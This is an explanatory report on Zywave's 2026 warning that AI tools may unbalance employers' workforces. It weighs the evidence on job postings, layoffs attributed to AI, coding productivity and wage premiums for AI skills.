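# The August 2026 warning that AI tools could unbalance employers' workforces

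## What the Zywave report says

Zywave's *HR Midyear Market Outlook* (2026) is a report on the American workforce for insurance brokers who advise the heads of human resources (HR) departments. Zywave is a Milwaukee software company that supplies brokers and insurers with quoting tools, data and ready-made written content. It released the report on 24 August 2026, together with outlooks on commercial insurance, employee benefits and wellness (Lagonsin, 2026, *Zywave reports say AI reshapes insurance & HR markets*). One of the HR report's five parts covers artificial intelligence (AI). The other four cover gig work, burnout, employees' confidence in the labour market, and an extra payday in 2026 for employers who pay every two weeks.

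The trade publication Human Resources Director (HRD) covered the part on AI on 28 August. HRD's *AI tools create workforce imbalance risk for employers, report warns* (2026) describes a warning that employers may keep too many people in work that AI can do, and may lose or fail to develop the people they will need. "Workforce imbalance" here means that surplus together with a shortage of people who can use AI or later lead. The phrase may be HRD's own, since it appears in the headline and opening sentence but never in quotation marks as Zywave's wording.

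Zywave, an insurance software company, writes staffing advice that insurance brokers pass on to employers. Many American employers buy health and liability insurance through a broker, and brokers use free advice to keep those clients. LHD Benefit Advisors' *2026 Employee Benefits Market Outlook* (2026), for instance, has the broker's name on the cover and Zywave's copyright notice inside. For two days after it released the midyear outlooks, Zywave scheduled a webinar, *Q3 Broker Content Trends*, on how brokers can time such material to retain clients and sell them more.

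Zywave also sells AI. In July 2026 it launched Apex, a platform whose software agents research prospective clients, write and send sales emails, and rank policies that are coming up for renewal. Zywave promotes Apex by saying that insurance salespeople spend more than 60% of their time on back-office work that technology can handle. So Zywave is telling employers that AI reduces the need for staff while selling AI that does some of the work. Its claim is therefore worth checking against outside data, though the conflict of interest is no reason to dismiss it. The warning against cutting junior jobs is slightly more credible because it is less useful to a seller of automation.

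### The argument, claim by claim

According to HRD's paraphrase, Zywave starts from the claim that AI adoption is already reducing the work that requires staff. HRD's examples are Claude and Copilot, AI assistants that do mundane tasks more cheaply. The reduction an employer should expect depends on the occupation. Researchers compare occupations by AI exposure, a score for how much of an occupation's work current AI tools could do or speed up. A payroll clerk would score high and a roofer low. The University of Minnesota Duluth's *You’ve got your degree–now what?* draws on six earlier studies for a composite score that combines the automation potential of skills and tasks, productivity gains, and observed AI use.

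A high score does not show what will happen to the clerk. In automating use, AI does a task in a worker's place, such as answering a customer's question about a late parcel without an employee seeing it. In complementary use, AI helps the worker do the task, such as by drafting a reply for the employee to use. Deloitte cites research in which this kind of assistance made customer service agents 15% more productive on average, and the least experienced 34% more. Even complementary use can reduce the need for staff, since a team that can answer 15% more questions needs fewer people if the number of questions stays the same.

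The second claim is that demand is growing for employees who can work alongside AI, and that they can command a wage premium. An AI-capable worker can use AI tools well enough to do more or better work in an ordinary job. For example, an office manager might have Copilot draft the monthly report and catch its mistakes. A wage premium is the extra pay, as a percentage, that goes with a skill among otherwise similar jobs or workers. If an office manager's job normally pays $50,000 and the same job with AI skills pays $55,000, the premium is 10%.

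Published premiums can be far larger. PwC's *AI reshapes global labour market into two distinct paths, rewarding human skills* (2026) puts the average premium for AI skills at 62%, which would raise that office manager's salary to $81,000. But PwC's figure is for jobs that require specific AI skills, and definitions of AI skills often include many that ordinary office work doesn't use. KPMG's analysis of job adverts, for example, counts machine learning, computer vision and model training as well as prompt engineering. The pay of specialists who build AI probably accounts for some of the premium in figures like these, so 62% isn't a reliable estimate of the raise needed to keep a good office manager.

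Employers who ignore either of the two claims risk both "overstaffing roles that AI can absorb" and losing the people who know how to use it, according to Zywave, as quoted by HRD. A firm could face both risks at the same time. For example, it could keep paying five people to retype invoices while the one colleague who had automated half the job leaves for a competitor.

Zywave also warns about cutting the entry-level pipeline, the yearly intake of inexperienced staff from whom an employer later promotes its experts and managers. It argues that this may save money in the short term but puts the development of future mid-level managers at risk. The saving is tempting because the harm is delayed. An accounting firm that hires fifteen graduates each autumn, and expects three of them to be managers eight years later, can hire five instead and not notice a shortage of managers for years. The insurance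 brokerage magazine Leader's Edge (2026) gave much the same warning in its September issue, adding that the problem is urgent because baby boomers are retiring just as employers consider cutting the intake.

The warning is based on the assumption that people learn something in junior jobs that they can't learn elsewhere. Codified knowledge, such as the rules for claiming a tax deduction, is written down and can be learned from text. Tacit knowledge, such as how to sense on a phone call that a polite client is about to leave, comes only through practice and working with experienced people. The distinction is less clear in the customer service case. According to Deloitte, the novices gained most because the AI gave them suggestions that senior agents had often passed on informally, even though AI tools learn mostly from text and might be expected to take over only codified knowledge.

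Zywave recommends that employers invest now in reskilling workers for jobs done with AI. It expects the gap between AI-capable and "AI-excluded" workers to widen, and says that organisations already fluent with the tools will find it easier to attract staff. World Economic Forum (2025) recommended a wider set of measures, combining reskilling with redeployment, cross-training and natural attrition, and noted that only 46% of organisations build workforce planning into their AI plans.

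Zywave offers the full report as a download, but these claims circulate mainly through its landing page, its press release and HRD's story, so the wording people quote may not be Zywave's own. Zywave (2026), the press release for all four outlooks, includes the claim that entry-level pipelines are thinning but nothing about pay or future managers.

| Claim | Zywave landing page | Zywave press release | HRD story |
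|---|---|---|---|
| AI reduces work that needs staff | AI is "redirecting work", not eliminating it uniformly | AI absorbs routine administrative tasks | Yes, in paraphrase |
| AI-capable workers are in demand and earn more | Demand for analytical, technical and creative work only | Same, with nothing on pay | Yes, in paraphrase |
| Ignoring either side risks overstaffing and lost talent | No | No | Yes, in direct quotation |
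| Entry-level cuts endanger future managers | No | Thinning pipelines only | Managers in paraphrase, thinning pipelines in quotation |
| Employers should reskill now | No | No | Yes, in direct quotation |

### Where the advice pulls against itself

The jobs AI can absorb are often the entry-level ones that Zywave wants employers to keep. According to Robert Half, a recruitment company, AI increasingly handles or supports tasks that once helped train workers, such as data entry, basic analysis, customer service and administrative coordination. ZipRecruiter's *More Jobs, Higher Bar* (2026) reports that 38% of employers had shifted basic data processing from entry-level workers to AI.

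Suppose a brokerage has six junior employees who copy client details into quote forms, and AI cuts the job to two people's work. The firm then has four people too many, according to Zywave's warning about overstaffing. But Zywave's warning about the pipeline implies that the firm should think hard before letting them go or hiring fewer next year. Both warnings can be right, because one is about this year's payroll and the other is about who will run the office in the 2030s. The firm can give the juniors different work or keep some surplus staff as a training cost. Zywave's advice on reskilling leans towards different work, but neither HRD's story nor the press release covers how many juniors to keep or what they should do once the forms are automated. Some employers are instead asking for more experience, with 31% of ZipRecruiter's respondents having raised the requirements for entry-level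 jobs as a result of the shift to AI.

HRD's description of the report also differs somewhat from Zywave's press release. HRD describes AI as delivering real reductions in the work that requires headcount. The press release has the heading "AI is redrawing the workforce, not shrinking it" and describes the labour market data as pointing to "reallocation, not reductions".

These statements are compatible if one distinguishes the work that requires people from the number of people employed. If AI takes over two people's worth of paperwork in an HR department of ten, the employer can dismiss two people, move two to planning, or wait for two to resign and not replace them. In every case, less of the work requires staff. If two people move to planning, the department stays at ten and the workforce has been redrawn, as Zywave puts it. If the employer waits for resignations, nobody loses a job,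 but two openings that might have gone to beginners disappear.

Zywave's press release seems to describe both a shift in existing employees' work and a reduction in entry-level hiring. It says AI frees existing staff for strategy, "though entry-level pipelines are thinning as a result". That reduction affects people who have not yet been hired. HRD's account fits this reading. It cites the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which found that AI was the leading reason for job cuts in the first half of 2026. It then quotes Zywave as calling the full picture "more nuanced", with structural shifts that are quieter than layoffs and in many ways matter more.

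According to the landing page, job postings after ChatGPT's launch fell 13% for structured, repetitive occupations and rose 20% for analytical, technical or creative ones. These figures don't show whether the workforce as a whole is shrinking, because postings measure openings rather than staff, and the two percentages can't be combined into an overall change without knowing the size of each group. An individual employer can also shrink while the overall workforce does not. The earlier benefits outlook that LHD Benefit Advisors passed on to clients reported cuts of 14,000 corporate jobs at Amazon and 4,000 customer support jobs at Salesforce, but also possible growth in energy and data centres.

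That earlier outlook was also more doubtful about AI. It cited a Boston Consulting Group survey in which 60% of firms reported minimal improvement in revenue or costs despite heavy investment, and it suggested that some employers might be using AI as an excuse to cut costs. By August, Zywave was treating AI-driven reductions as real. AI tools improved a great deal in between, so the change of tone may be justified, but a reader would want to see the figures behind it.

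### What kind of evidence this is

Zywave's landing page describes the HR outlook as a report that "compiles" midyear developments, and its figures come from other sources. The most prominent is from a survey by the consultancy Mercer, in which nearly all executives and HR leaders expected AI to reduce headcount within two years. By contrast, for its own 2026 Broker Services Survey, Zywave (2026) gathered responses from more than 1,400 US employers and explained that it had used weighted averages. The HR outlook looks like a summary of other organizations' research with advice added, so the reliability of its warning depends on those studies.

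According to the landing page, 39% of US workers now freelance, and analysts project that freelancers will be more than half of the workforce by 2027. That would be a rise of more than eleven percentage points in about a year, which is hard to believe. The projection had already appeared in NIS Benefits' *5 Attraction and Retention Trends to Monitor in 2026*, a bulletin under Zywave's copyright that credits its freelancing figures to the data company Statista and carries a disclaimer that it is not professional advice. This doesn't bear directly on the argument about AI, but digests like these can repeat numbers without testing them, so it makes sense to check the original sources before relying on Zywave's figures.

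HRD also added background figures from the British Standards Institution on employers who have cut entry-level roles. Those figures are not Zywave's findings. HRD doesn't make clear whether Zywave's report uses the Challenger count.

### The chain of claims

Zywave's warning holds in full only if a series of separate claims is true, and the evidence for them is of very uneven quality. Payroll records and job adverts can show what happened to junior hiring up to 2026. Nobody can yet count the mid-level managers who will be missing in 2034. In order, the claims are:

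1. AI tools reduce the staff time that existing work takes, by enough to change how many people an employer needs.
2. AI-capable workers earn more than similar colleagues, and employers who don't reward the skill lose them.
3. Employers who weigh a junior hire against an AI tool tend to choose the tool.
4. Entry-level hiring has fallen, and AI is a cause of the fall and not just a companion to a weak market.
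5. Junior work is how people become experienced staff, and other kinds of training don't replace it.
6. Employers who cut their intake can't simply hire experienced people from competitors later, because too many competitors will have cut theirs as well.
7. Reskilling and better-designed junior jobs would prevent the shortage, at a price employers are willing to pay.

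## How AI tools reduce the work that needs staff

AI tools speed up tasks, but employers hire and dismiss people, so they have to convert the time saved into a number of staff. To work out how many fewer people it needs, an employer needs four figures: the share of staff time spent on tasks AI can do, how much of that time the tool saves, how much of the saved time is lost to checking, and how fast the amount of work is growing.

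### From tasks to posts

Suppose 20people handle claims at an insurer and spend 40% of their time on tasks that AI can do, such as summarising medical reports and filling in forms. That is 8 people's worth of work. An AI tool halves the time these tasks take, saving 4 people's worth. But someone has to compare the summaries with the reports, which takes 1 person's worth of time, a quarter of the saving. The tool therefore reduces the work that needs staff from 20 full-time posts to 17.

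If the number of claims then grows by 10%, the insurer needs 18.7 people, not 17:

staff needed = current staff × (1 − share of time × part saved × part of the saving kept) × (1 + growth)

18.7 = 20 × (1 − 0.40 × 0.50 × 0.75) × 1.10

An exposure score for claims handlers would correspond only to the 40% of their work that the tool can help with. Even if the tool did those tasks instantly and without mistakes, it would free at most 8 of the 20 posts. The actual number depends heavily on how long staff spend checking the tool's work. If the tool saved the equivalent of 4 posts but checking took up three quarters of that time, it would free only 1. If claims also rose by 10%, the insurer would need 20.9 people and would have to hire.

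Growth can also hide the effect of the tool. With 10% more claims, the insurer would have needed 22 people without AI. It has 1.3 fewer posts than it started with, but 3.3 fewer than it would have needed without the tool. The difference is two people it never hired, who would not be counted in any layoff announcement.

If all 20 staff do a similar mix of work, freeing three posts' worth of work gives each of them back about six hours of a 40-hour week, rather than leaving three people with nothing to do. To reduce the payroll, a manager has to regroup the remaining work into 17 jobs. That is easy if three of the 20 only filled in forms, and harder if everyone filled in a few.

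Employers can also use the saved hours for other work. In Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026), Andy Challenger of the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas describes a large company where AI now answers employees' questions about the handbook and their benefits, and HR staff use the time for longer career conversations with employees. Sometimes AI doesn't save hours at all. Wilkins (2026), in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*, cites a report by the workplace analytics company ActivTrak in which people who used AI at work worked 90 minutes more a day than people who didn't. Busy people may be quicker to try AI, so this doesn't prove that the tools lengthen the day, but it does suggest that saved time won't automatically leave employers with spare staff.

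### The job adverts behind Zywave's figures

The 13% fall and 20% rise in job postings on Zywave's landing page match the results of *Displacement or Complementarity?* (2025), by Zakerinia, Chen and Srinivasan. Azpúrua (2026) explains the three researchers' method in *Enhance or Eliminate?*, an article for Harvard Business School, where Suraj Srinivasan teaches.

They used a dataset of job postings that covers nearly all American vancancies from 2019 to March 2025. To score occupations, they had ChatGPT sort more than 19,000 tasks from over 900 occupations by whether generative AI could automate them. Occupations made up mostly of structured, repetitive tasks got a high automation score. They also gave each occupation an augmentation score, which is high when AI can do some of the tasks and people must do the rest. Financial analysts score high on augmentation because AI can process market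 data but the analysts still have to decide what to buy. Microbiologists and clinical neuropsychologists also score high.

The researchers found that postings fell by 13% in the automation-prone occupations and grew by 20% in the augmentation-prone ones after the public launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. Employers also listed 7% fewer of the skills they had previously asked for in automation-prone jobs, and they asked for more AI skills, such as prompt writing, in augmentation-prone jobs.

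The 13% fall fits the insurer's calculation where AI can do a large share of the work and the amount of work isn't growing much. The 20% rise is harder to explain by time savings alone, because faster work reduces the need for staff unless demand for the output grows. Employers may have wanted more analysis once it became cheaper, but job postings can't show whether they did.

Job postings also rise and fall by larger percentages than employment does. If 4 of the insurer's 20 claims handlers leave each year and it replaces only 3 of them, its adverts fall by 25% and its staff by 5%. A 13% fall in postings could therefore accompany a much smaller fall in jobs.

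The timing is also a problem. Liberty Street Economics' *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (2026), a post on the blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, notes that overall hiring has slowed since ChatGPT's release. Comparing occupations accounts for a slowdown that affects all of them equally, but doesn't fully account for one that hits some industries harder. The largest reductions in the Harvard study were in finance and technology. Technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic and interest rates rose steeply in 2022, so some of that fall would probably have happened without AI.

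Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026), by contrast, compared occupations by how exposed they are to generative AI and found no statistically significant response in job postings or layoffs as the technology spread. On average, the American workers they surveyed put their chance of losing their own job to it within two years at 20%. The finding on postings and layoffs may conflict less with the Harvard result than it seems to, because a general exposure score can put jobs that AI automates together with jobs that AI assists, and a fall in one group could cancel out a rise in the other. Alternatively, the Harvard result may depend on how ChatGPT classified the tasks. Its classifications are estimates of what AI could do, which may differ from how employers were using it.

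The data also end in March 2025, well over a year before Zywave published its outlook. AI tools have become far more capable since then, so the 13% figure is a poor guide to what employers are doing now, and the current effect could well be larger.

### Layoffs that employers attribute to AI

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that employers hire to help dismissed staff find new work, publishes a monthly count of the job cuts that American employers announce, sorted by the reason the employer gives. It has listed AI as a separate reason since 2023.

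Sorting the announcements by cause takes some judgement, as two examples in Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *July 2026 Challenger Report* (2026) show. Visa said a 7% cut was part of an efficiency drive that relied on AI to change how people work, so Challenger, Gray & Christmas attributed those cuts to AI. Montefiore, a hospital system in the Bronx, eliminated 12 nursing positions in utilization review after it adopted software from Datavant. The nurses' union said the hospital was replacing people with AI, which hospital leaders called misleading. Datavant advertises AI tools, but the hospital hadn't made clear which product it was using. Challenger, Gray & Christmas put the 12 positions in a separate category, "Technological Update (possibly AI)".

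Monthly counts of job cuts attributed to AI vary widely. AI was the leading reason for job cuts from March to July, and Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2026) for May has the highest monthly AI total so far. The count fell almost to zero in October and rose again in November, when consumer product makers and insurers, as well as technology companies, cited AI. The November and year-to-date AI figures below are from Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026), which reports on Challenger's December release.

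| Period | Announced cuts attributed to AI | Share of all announced cuts |
|---|---|---|
| All of 2025 | 54,836 | 5% |
| May 2026 | 38,579 | 40% |
| July 2026 | 10,970 | 33% |
| October 2026 | 1,265 | 3% |
| November 2026 | 20,992 | 28% |
| January to November 2026 | 142,393 | 21% |

AI's share of job cuts has grown partly because other cuts have fallen. Employers announced 692,510 cuts of all kinds in the first eleven months of 2026, down 41% from the same period of 2025 (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*). The 2025 total included very large cuts to the federal workforce. The United States has around 160 million payroll jobs, so 142,393 cuts amount to less than one job in a thousand.

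Goldman Sachs has a similar count. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, compares the bank's figure of 208,000 layoffs blamed on AI with 319,000 new construction jobs building data centres. Wilkins reports that the 208,000 covers May 2023 to October 2026 and includes about 1,200 layoffs in October. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' total to the end of October works out at about 193,000. The two counts are close enough, especially for October, that they probably draw on many of the same announcements, so Goldman's figure isn't much of an independent check. AI did create the construction jobs, but they are of little use to a graphic designer who has just lost a job, and many will end when the buildings are finished.

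Both counts depend on what companies say, and a company can blame AI for cuts when AI has taken over none of the work. According to Andy Challenger, naming AI "can win over investors while pushing current and prospective employees away". He says companies have gone from hedging about AI to citing it aggressively. A company may also cut staff to pay for AI. Some technology firms told CBS News (2026) that they were moving money from labour to AI investment. Challenger said in Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2026) for April that AI was replacing the money for those roles, whether or not it was replacing the jobs. If a software company dismisses 500 people to pay for more computing power, AI is in one sense the reason, but their work may still need doing.

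The change in what companies say also makes the growth in AI-related cuts since 2025 look larger than it was. Challenger, Gray & Christmas put 20,219 cuts in the "possibly AI" category in 2025, but only the 12 Montefiore positions in the first seven months of 2026. Cuts attributed to AI in those seven months totaled 112,713, about double the figure for all of 2025. With the "possibly AI" cuts added to both periods, the total rose by only half. That is still a large increase for a shorter period, but some of the apparent growth in automation is probably due to employers being more open about it.

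The reasons employers give for layoffs can also hide the effect of AI. Montefiore's new contract would require it to meet union leaders if AI were replacing staff, which gives the hospital a reason to avoid mentioning AI. Challenger expects companies to become more careful as regulation takes shape. *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports a finding by the Goldman economist Joseph Briggs that companies have historically saved automation layoffs for downturns. An employer that waits for a bad year to remove posts it no longer needs could truthfully cite "market and economic conditions", the most common reason given from September to November 2026. Counts of announced layoffs also omit jobs that were never filled, such as the two claims handlers the insurer did not hire.

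Announced layoffs also may not have happened yet. Procter & Gamble said in November that it would reduce its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. Challenger, Gray & Christmas records the announced figure even when a company spreads the cuts over several years, so one month's total can include jobs that won't be cut for years. CME Group (2026), which runs financial exchanges, advises caution with the count for this reason.

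These counts are good evidence that employers now use AI to explain layoffs, and that the explanation has spread beyond technology companies, but much weaker evidence of how much work AI has taken over. Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour data company Lightcast, told Human Resources Director that she doesn't see AI replacing large numbers of workers in the labour data.

### Faster coding, fewer extra releases

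Faster work can fail to reduce the need for staff. This is easiest to see in software development, because programmers use AI heavily and their tools record each stage of the work. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and combined the developers' public activity with Microsoft's records of which AI tools they used.

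Demirer and colleagues studied three generations of AI coding tools. Autocomplete suggests the next lines as a developer types. Interactive agents write and edit code alongside the developer. Autonomous agents work on a task independently and return finished code. The researchers matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer from the same calendar week one year earlier. A same-year comparison group would have been misleading because many developers who appeared not to use AI were using it privately.

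Developers save their work in small bundles of changes called commits. They then submit the changes for colleagues to review, in what is called a pull request, and eventually package the result as a release for users. The effect of adopting all three kinds of tool shrinks at each stage:

| Measure of work | Level after adoption (1 = no change) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
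| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Developers were producing 180% more commits but only 30% more releases. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the work that people still do, such as reviewing code and preparing a product for launch. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human work that follows, which measures how well more of one can make up for a lack of the other. At zero, extra code would be useless without extra review, so an estimate of 0.25 suggests that extra code can make up for only a little missing review.

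A simplified version of their model shows how tight the limit is. Suppose output depends equally on code and review, and both start at 1:

output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × review⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent of −3 corresponds to an elasticity of 0.25. If AI doubles the code and the amount of review stays the same, output rises by 21%. If AI produces unlimited code, output rises by only 26%. The equal weights are invented, but the model has a ceiling like this whenever the elasticity is below 1.

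The number of developers an employer appears to need therefore depends heavily on how it measures output. A manager with 20 developers who counted commits might conclude that 7 could now do the same work (20 ÷ 2.8). Counting releases would give about 15. A team of 7 would probably spend its days reviewing code and still fall behind. Even 15 is a rough figure, because releases differ in size and the study could measure quality only indirectly.

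A company can easily choose a measure that makes AI look better than it is. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a mid-sized company that had ordered its engineers to double the number of pull requests they merged. But a merged pull request is only a step toward a product, so a company could meet such a target without giving its customers twice as much.

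Demirer and colleagues also checked whether anyone used the extra software, using data from the Apple, Google Play and Chrome stores and from SourceForge, a software download site. New apps had become more common since mid-2025, especially in the Apple and Chrome stores, but total use of new apps in their first three months hadn't risen on any of the four sites. A growing share of new apps didn't attract even a modest number of users. Those apps may have been worse, or people may need time to discover them, and the data aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

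Slow review protects jobs because the company still needs people to do the reviewing, whereas weak demand puts jobs at risk. A company that can't sell 30% more software may decide to produce the same amount with fewer developers. In the insurer's calculation, this is the case where growth is zero and 17 people are enough.

The result applies elsewhere only to a limited extent, because the study leaves out software that companies write for internal use and because programming is further ahead with AI than most office work. The human share may also shrink. Demirer and colleagues note that better tools could write code that needs less review or take over later stages, so employers planning several years ahead should allow for this.

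### Cuts that employers take back

Some employers find out after layoffs that they misjudged how many staff they needed. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia decided to cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot, but reversed the decision in August 2025. The bank admitted that its assessment of the roles had been mistaken, and the employees' union said that call volumes had been rising. If the union was right, the bank had failed to allow for growing demand.

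The research company Gartner expects many more reversals. According to *A costly mistake?* (Cawley, 2026), published in September, employers will need within the next few years to rehire a third of the people they dismissed because of AI. Nobody can yet check this forecast against actual rehiring. It also implies that employers won't need to rehire the other two thirds. An employer that cuts too many jobs would still pay for both severance and recruitment, and might find that the people who knew the work best had taken other jobs.

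## Why AI-capable workers earn more and how employers lose them

An insurer that needs 17 claims handlers instead of 20 would want to keep those who use the new tools best. Zywave's second claim is that these workers earn more than their colleagues, and that employers who ignore this will lose them. Economists have made many estimates of the pay gap, ranging from about 8% to 62%. There is less evidence on departures, and the best-known figures come from surveys of what people intend to do.

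### How researchers estimate the premium

Most estimates come from job adverts. Researchers mark every advert that asks for an AI skill and compare the pay it offers with the pay in other adverts. A plain average would mislead, because AI adverts tend to be for well-paid professional jobs, so careful researchers fit an equation that holds other features of the job constant:

log(salary) = a + b × AI + industry + education + experience + state + year

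Here AI is 1 if the advert lists an AI skill and 0 if it doesn't. Because the salary is in logarithms, b is roughly the premium as a fraction. If b is 0.10, salaries are about 10% higher in adverts that list an AI skill than in other adverts from the same industry, state and year with the same education and experience requirements.

*Pay and Beyond* (Castaneda, Bone and Stephany, 2025) used an equation of this kind on ten million American job adverts from 2018 to 2025. It estimated the premium at 15% to 20% before ChatGPT's release and almost 30% by the end of 2025. Only about 36% of the adverts stated a salary, though the share was nearly the same for AI jobs and other jobs.

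The 30% estimate doesn't control for occupation. Suppose a bank advertises for a machine learning engineer and a branch manager, and both jobs require a degree and five years' experience. If the engineer's job pays $40,000 more, the equation attributes the difference to AI skills, but the branch manager couldn't earn that much more by learning to use a chatbot.

PwC's much larger premium, 62% in its *2026 Global AI Jobs Barometer* (2026), seems to come from a looser comparison. According to the note under its chart, PwC splits the adverts within each sector into AI jobs and all other jobs and takes the difference in pay, although it describes the premium as a comparison between similar roles with and without AI skills. The 2025 edition put the premium at 56%, which Smart Humain's *PwC AI Jobs Barometer Shows 56% Wage Premium for AI Skills* and many others repeated. The 2026 edition gives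 the previous year's figure as 57%, perhaps after a revision.

If PwC makes no further adjustment, the premium depends heavily on what other jobs a sector advertises. It is 118% in consumer markets and 16% in government. A supermarket chain's AI adverts may be for data scientists and most of its other adverts for shop staff, which would produce a large premium even if knowing AI did not raise any data scientist's pay.

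PwC's estimate of the UK wage premium for AI skills rose from 11% in 2024 to 34.2% in 2025, according to Employment Hero's *AI Skills Now Pay 34% More in the UK* (2026). The market value of a skill is unlikely to triple in a year. The mix of jobs probably changed, since the number of British adverts asking for specialist AI skills rose from about 112,000 to about 180,000 over the same period.

Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín (2026), in *The Wage Effects of Generative AI*, made a much closer comparison. They used online professional profiles, and compared people who listed a generative AI skill with people who didn't, within the same firm, occupation and metropolitan area. Those with the skill started on about 8% to 9% more. For an office manager whose job normally pays $50,000, the three estimates are far apart:

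| Source | Who is compared | Premium | Pay with AI skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| PwC, 2026 edition | AI adverts and other adverts in the same sector | 62% | $81,000 |
| Castaneda and colleagues, end of 2025 | Adverts with the same industry, state, education and experience | almost 30% | just under $65,000 |
| Azar and colleagues | Workers in the same firm, occupation and area | 8–9% | $54,000–$54,500 |

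The premium shrinks as the workers compared become more alike, which suggests that much of the larger figures comes from differences in pay between jobs. The last row is the most useful for an employer deciding what to pay an office manager.

Even 8% to 9% may overstate what the skill itself adds to pay. Azar and colleagues used estimates of starting pay rather than individual payslips. Their data supplier, Revelio, bases these estimates on adverts, salary websites, visa applications and a government survey, using features such as the firm, job title and seniority. So an AI-skilled worker can appear to earn more than a colleague because of a grander job title. People also choose what to put on their profiles, and someone seeking a better job has more reason to list AI.

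### Able people and loose definitions

More capable people probably learn AI first. If the office manager who earns $55,000 where others earn $50,000 is quick and well organised, she might have earned $53,000 without using Copilot. Only $2,000 of the $5,000 difference would then be due to AI.

In *AI Skills Improve Job Prospects*, Stephany, Teutloff and Leone (2026) showed 1,725 people with hiring experience, mostly in Britain and the United States, pairs of fictitious CVs and asked which candidate they would invite to an interview. The researchers assigned AI skills to the CVs at random to separate the effect of those skills from that of general ability. The skills raised the chance of an invitation by 8 to 15 percentage points.

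One of the three jobs was office assistant, where the AI skills were ordinary ones such as automated reporting and writing prompts for office tasks. The experiment is therefore better evidence about AI-capable workers than most of the wage studies, which tend to cover specialists. Recruiters gave nearly as much credit to candidates who only claimed the skills as to those with certificates. The main exception was office assistants without a degree, for whom a university certificate in AI raised the chance of an interview by up to 25 percentage points.

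The experiment is limited evidence for a wage premium, because nobody was hired or paid and an extra interview isn't a higher salary. A recruiter may also treat AI skills as a sign that the candidate is adaptable. If so, some of the effect is again a reward for general ability, which the recruiter has inferred from the AI skills.

The market may be paying AI-capable workers more for their AI skills or for their general ability. The difference matters a great deal to an employer who plans to train somebody else, because a course in Copilot won't make a disorganised person organised. It matters less to an employer who wants to keep the office manager, since she can take both her skills and her ability to a competitor.

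The definition of an AI skill is another problem. Castaneda and colleagues count an advert as an AI job if it names any of 279 artificial intelligence and machine learning skills. PwC gives prompt engineering as its example when it discusses the premium, but elsewhere it uses the same test, at least one AI-related skill, to count what it calls AI specialists. Many people who use AI well in an ordinary job were hired through adverts that didn't mention it, so the comparison counts their jobs as non-AI jobs.

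Advertised pay can also differ from what people end up earning. An advert shows what an employer offers new hires before negotiation, and the employer may not raise existing staff's pay to match. Payroll records show that base pay has barely adjusted to AI so far. If advertised pay has risen but actual pay hasn't, long-serving staff may have the most to gain by leaving.

Workers with AI skills can also earn more than their colleagues while pay in their occupation falls. Azar and colleagues found that by 2026 starting pay in occupations at the 90th percentile of exposure to generative AI had fallen about 11% relative to those at the 10th. Where the share of staff listing AI skills rose by ten percentage points, starting pay fell by about 1.5%. The data can't show that the spread of AI skills caused the fall, but a premium would normally shrink as the skill became common.

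### Which AI-capable people employers want

Demand for AI skills has grown quickly from a small base. KPMG found that American and British job adverts asking for these skills rose 57% between January 2024 and January 2026, while other adverts rose 2.4%. PwC found a similar gap in the group of countries it studied, 69% against 9%. Castaneda and colleagues estimate that AI jobs made up nearly 3.5% of American adverts by the end of 2025, up from between 1% and 1.5% before ChatGPT, and around 7% of adverts from the large companies in the S&P 500 share index.

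The growth is almost all in senior jobs. According to KPMG, executive postings that ask for AI skills nearly sextupled over the two years, while entry-level ones fell 12%. KPMG also measures how hard the jobs are to fill in Britain, using a tightness score that compares demand with the available supply of candidates. A higher score means harder hiring.

| Level of job asking for AI skills | Market tightness (UK) | Days to fill |
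|---|---|---|
| Entry level | 28% | 30 |
| Managers | 78% | 51 |
| Executives | 90% | 63 |

A sixfold rise among executives may still be a small number of jobs, and an advert for a vice-president can mention "AI strategy" without the employer expecting much skill with the tools. But the pattern matters because Zywave's warning treats AI-capable workers as one group. A department head who has rebuilt her team's work around AI can probably find another job quickly, while a graduate equally good with the tools has fewer openings to move to than two years ago.

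KPMG points out that employers are competing hardest for AI skills at senior levels, where people are least likely to have them. It cites evidence from the European Central Bank that workers aged 18 to 34 use AI at twice the rate of those aged 55 to 74.

### Why AI-capable people might leave

The simplest reason workers leave is a better offer, which may include more than money. Castaneda and colleagues found that AI job adverts were more likely than similar adverts to offer remote work and parental leave, but no more likely to offer paid leave or help with tuition. An employer who matches the salary could still lose someone who wants to work from home.

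Training can make such an offer more likely. HRD's *Should employers teach AI skills to workers who'll eventually leave?* describes employers who hand out AI tools and let staff work out the rest, for fear of training people for their competitors. Economists have long argued that employers train too little because rivals can hire trained staff without having paid for the training. In a Harris Poll survey for the education-benefits provider EdAssist, 42% of employees said their employer expected them to learn AI on their own.

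The figure people usually cite for this risk comes from the 2025 Work Reimagined survey, in which the accounting and consulting firm EY (2025) questioned 15,000 employees and 1,500 employers in 29 countries. Employees who had received more than 81 hours of AI training in a year reported saving 14 hours a week, compared with a median of eight. EY announced in November 2025 that they were also 55% more likely to leave.

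"Leave" here means that employees said they were likely to quit within 12 months, as 29% did overall. About 45% of the heavily trained intended to quit if the 55% is relative to all employees, or about 42% if it is relative to the rest of the sample. Both figures are high, but only 12% of EY's respondents had received that much training, and they are unlikely to be typical. Eighty-one hours is two working weeks, and the people who get it may work in technology jobs where changing employers is normal, or may have sought out the training because they were already planning to leave.

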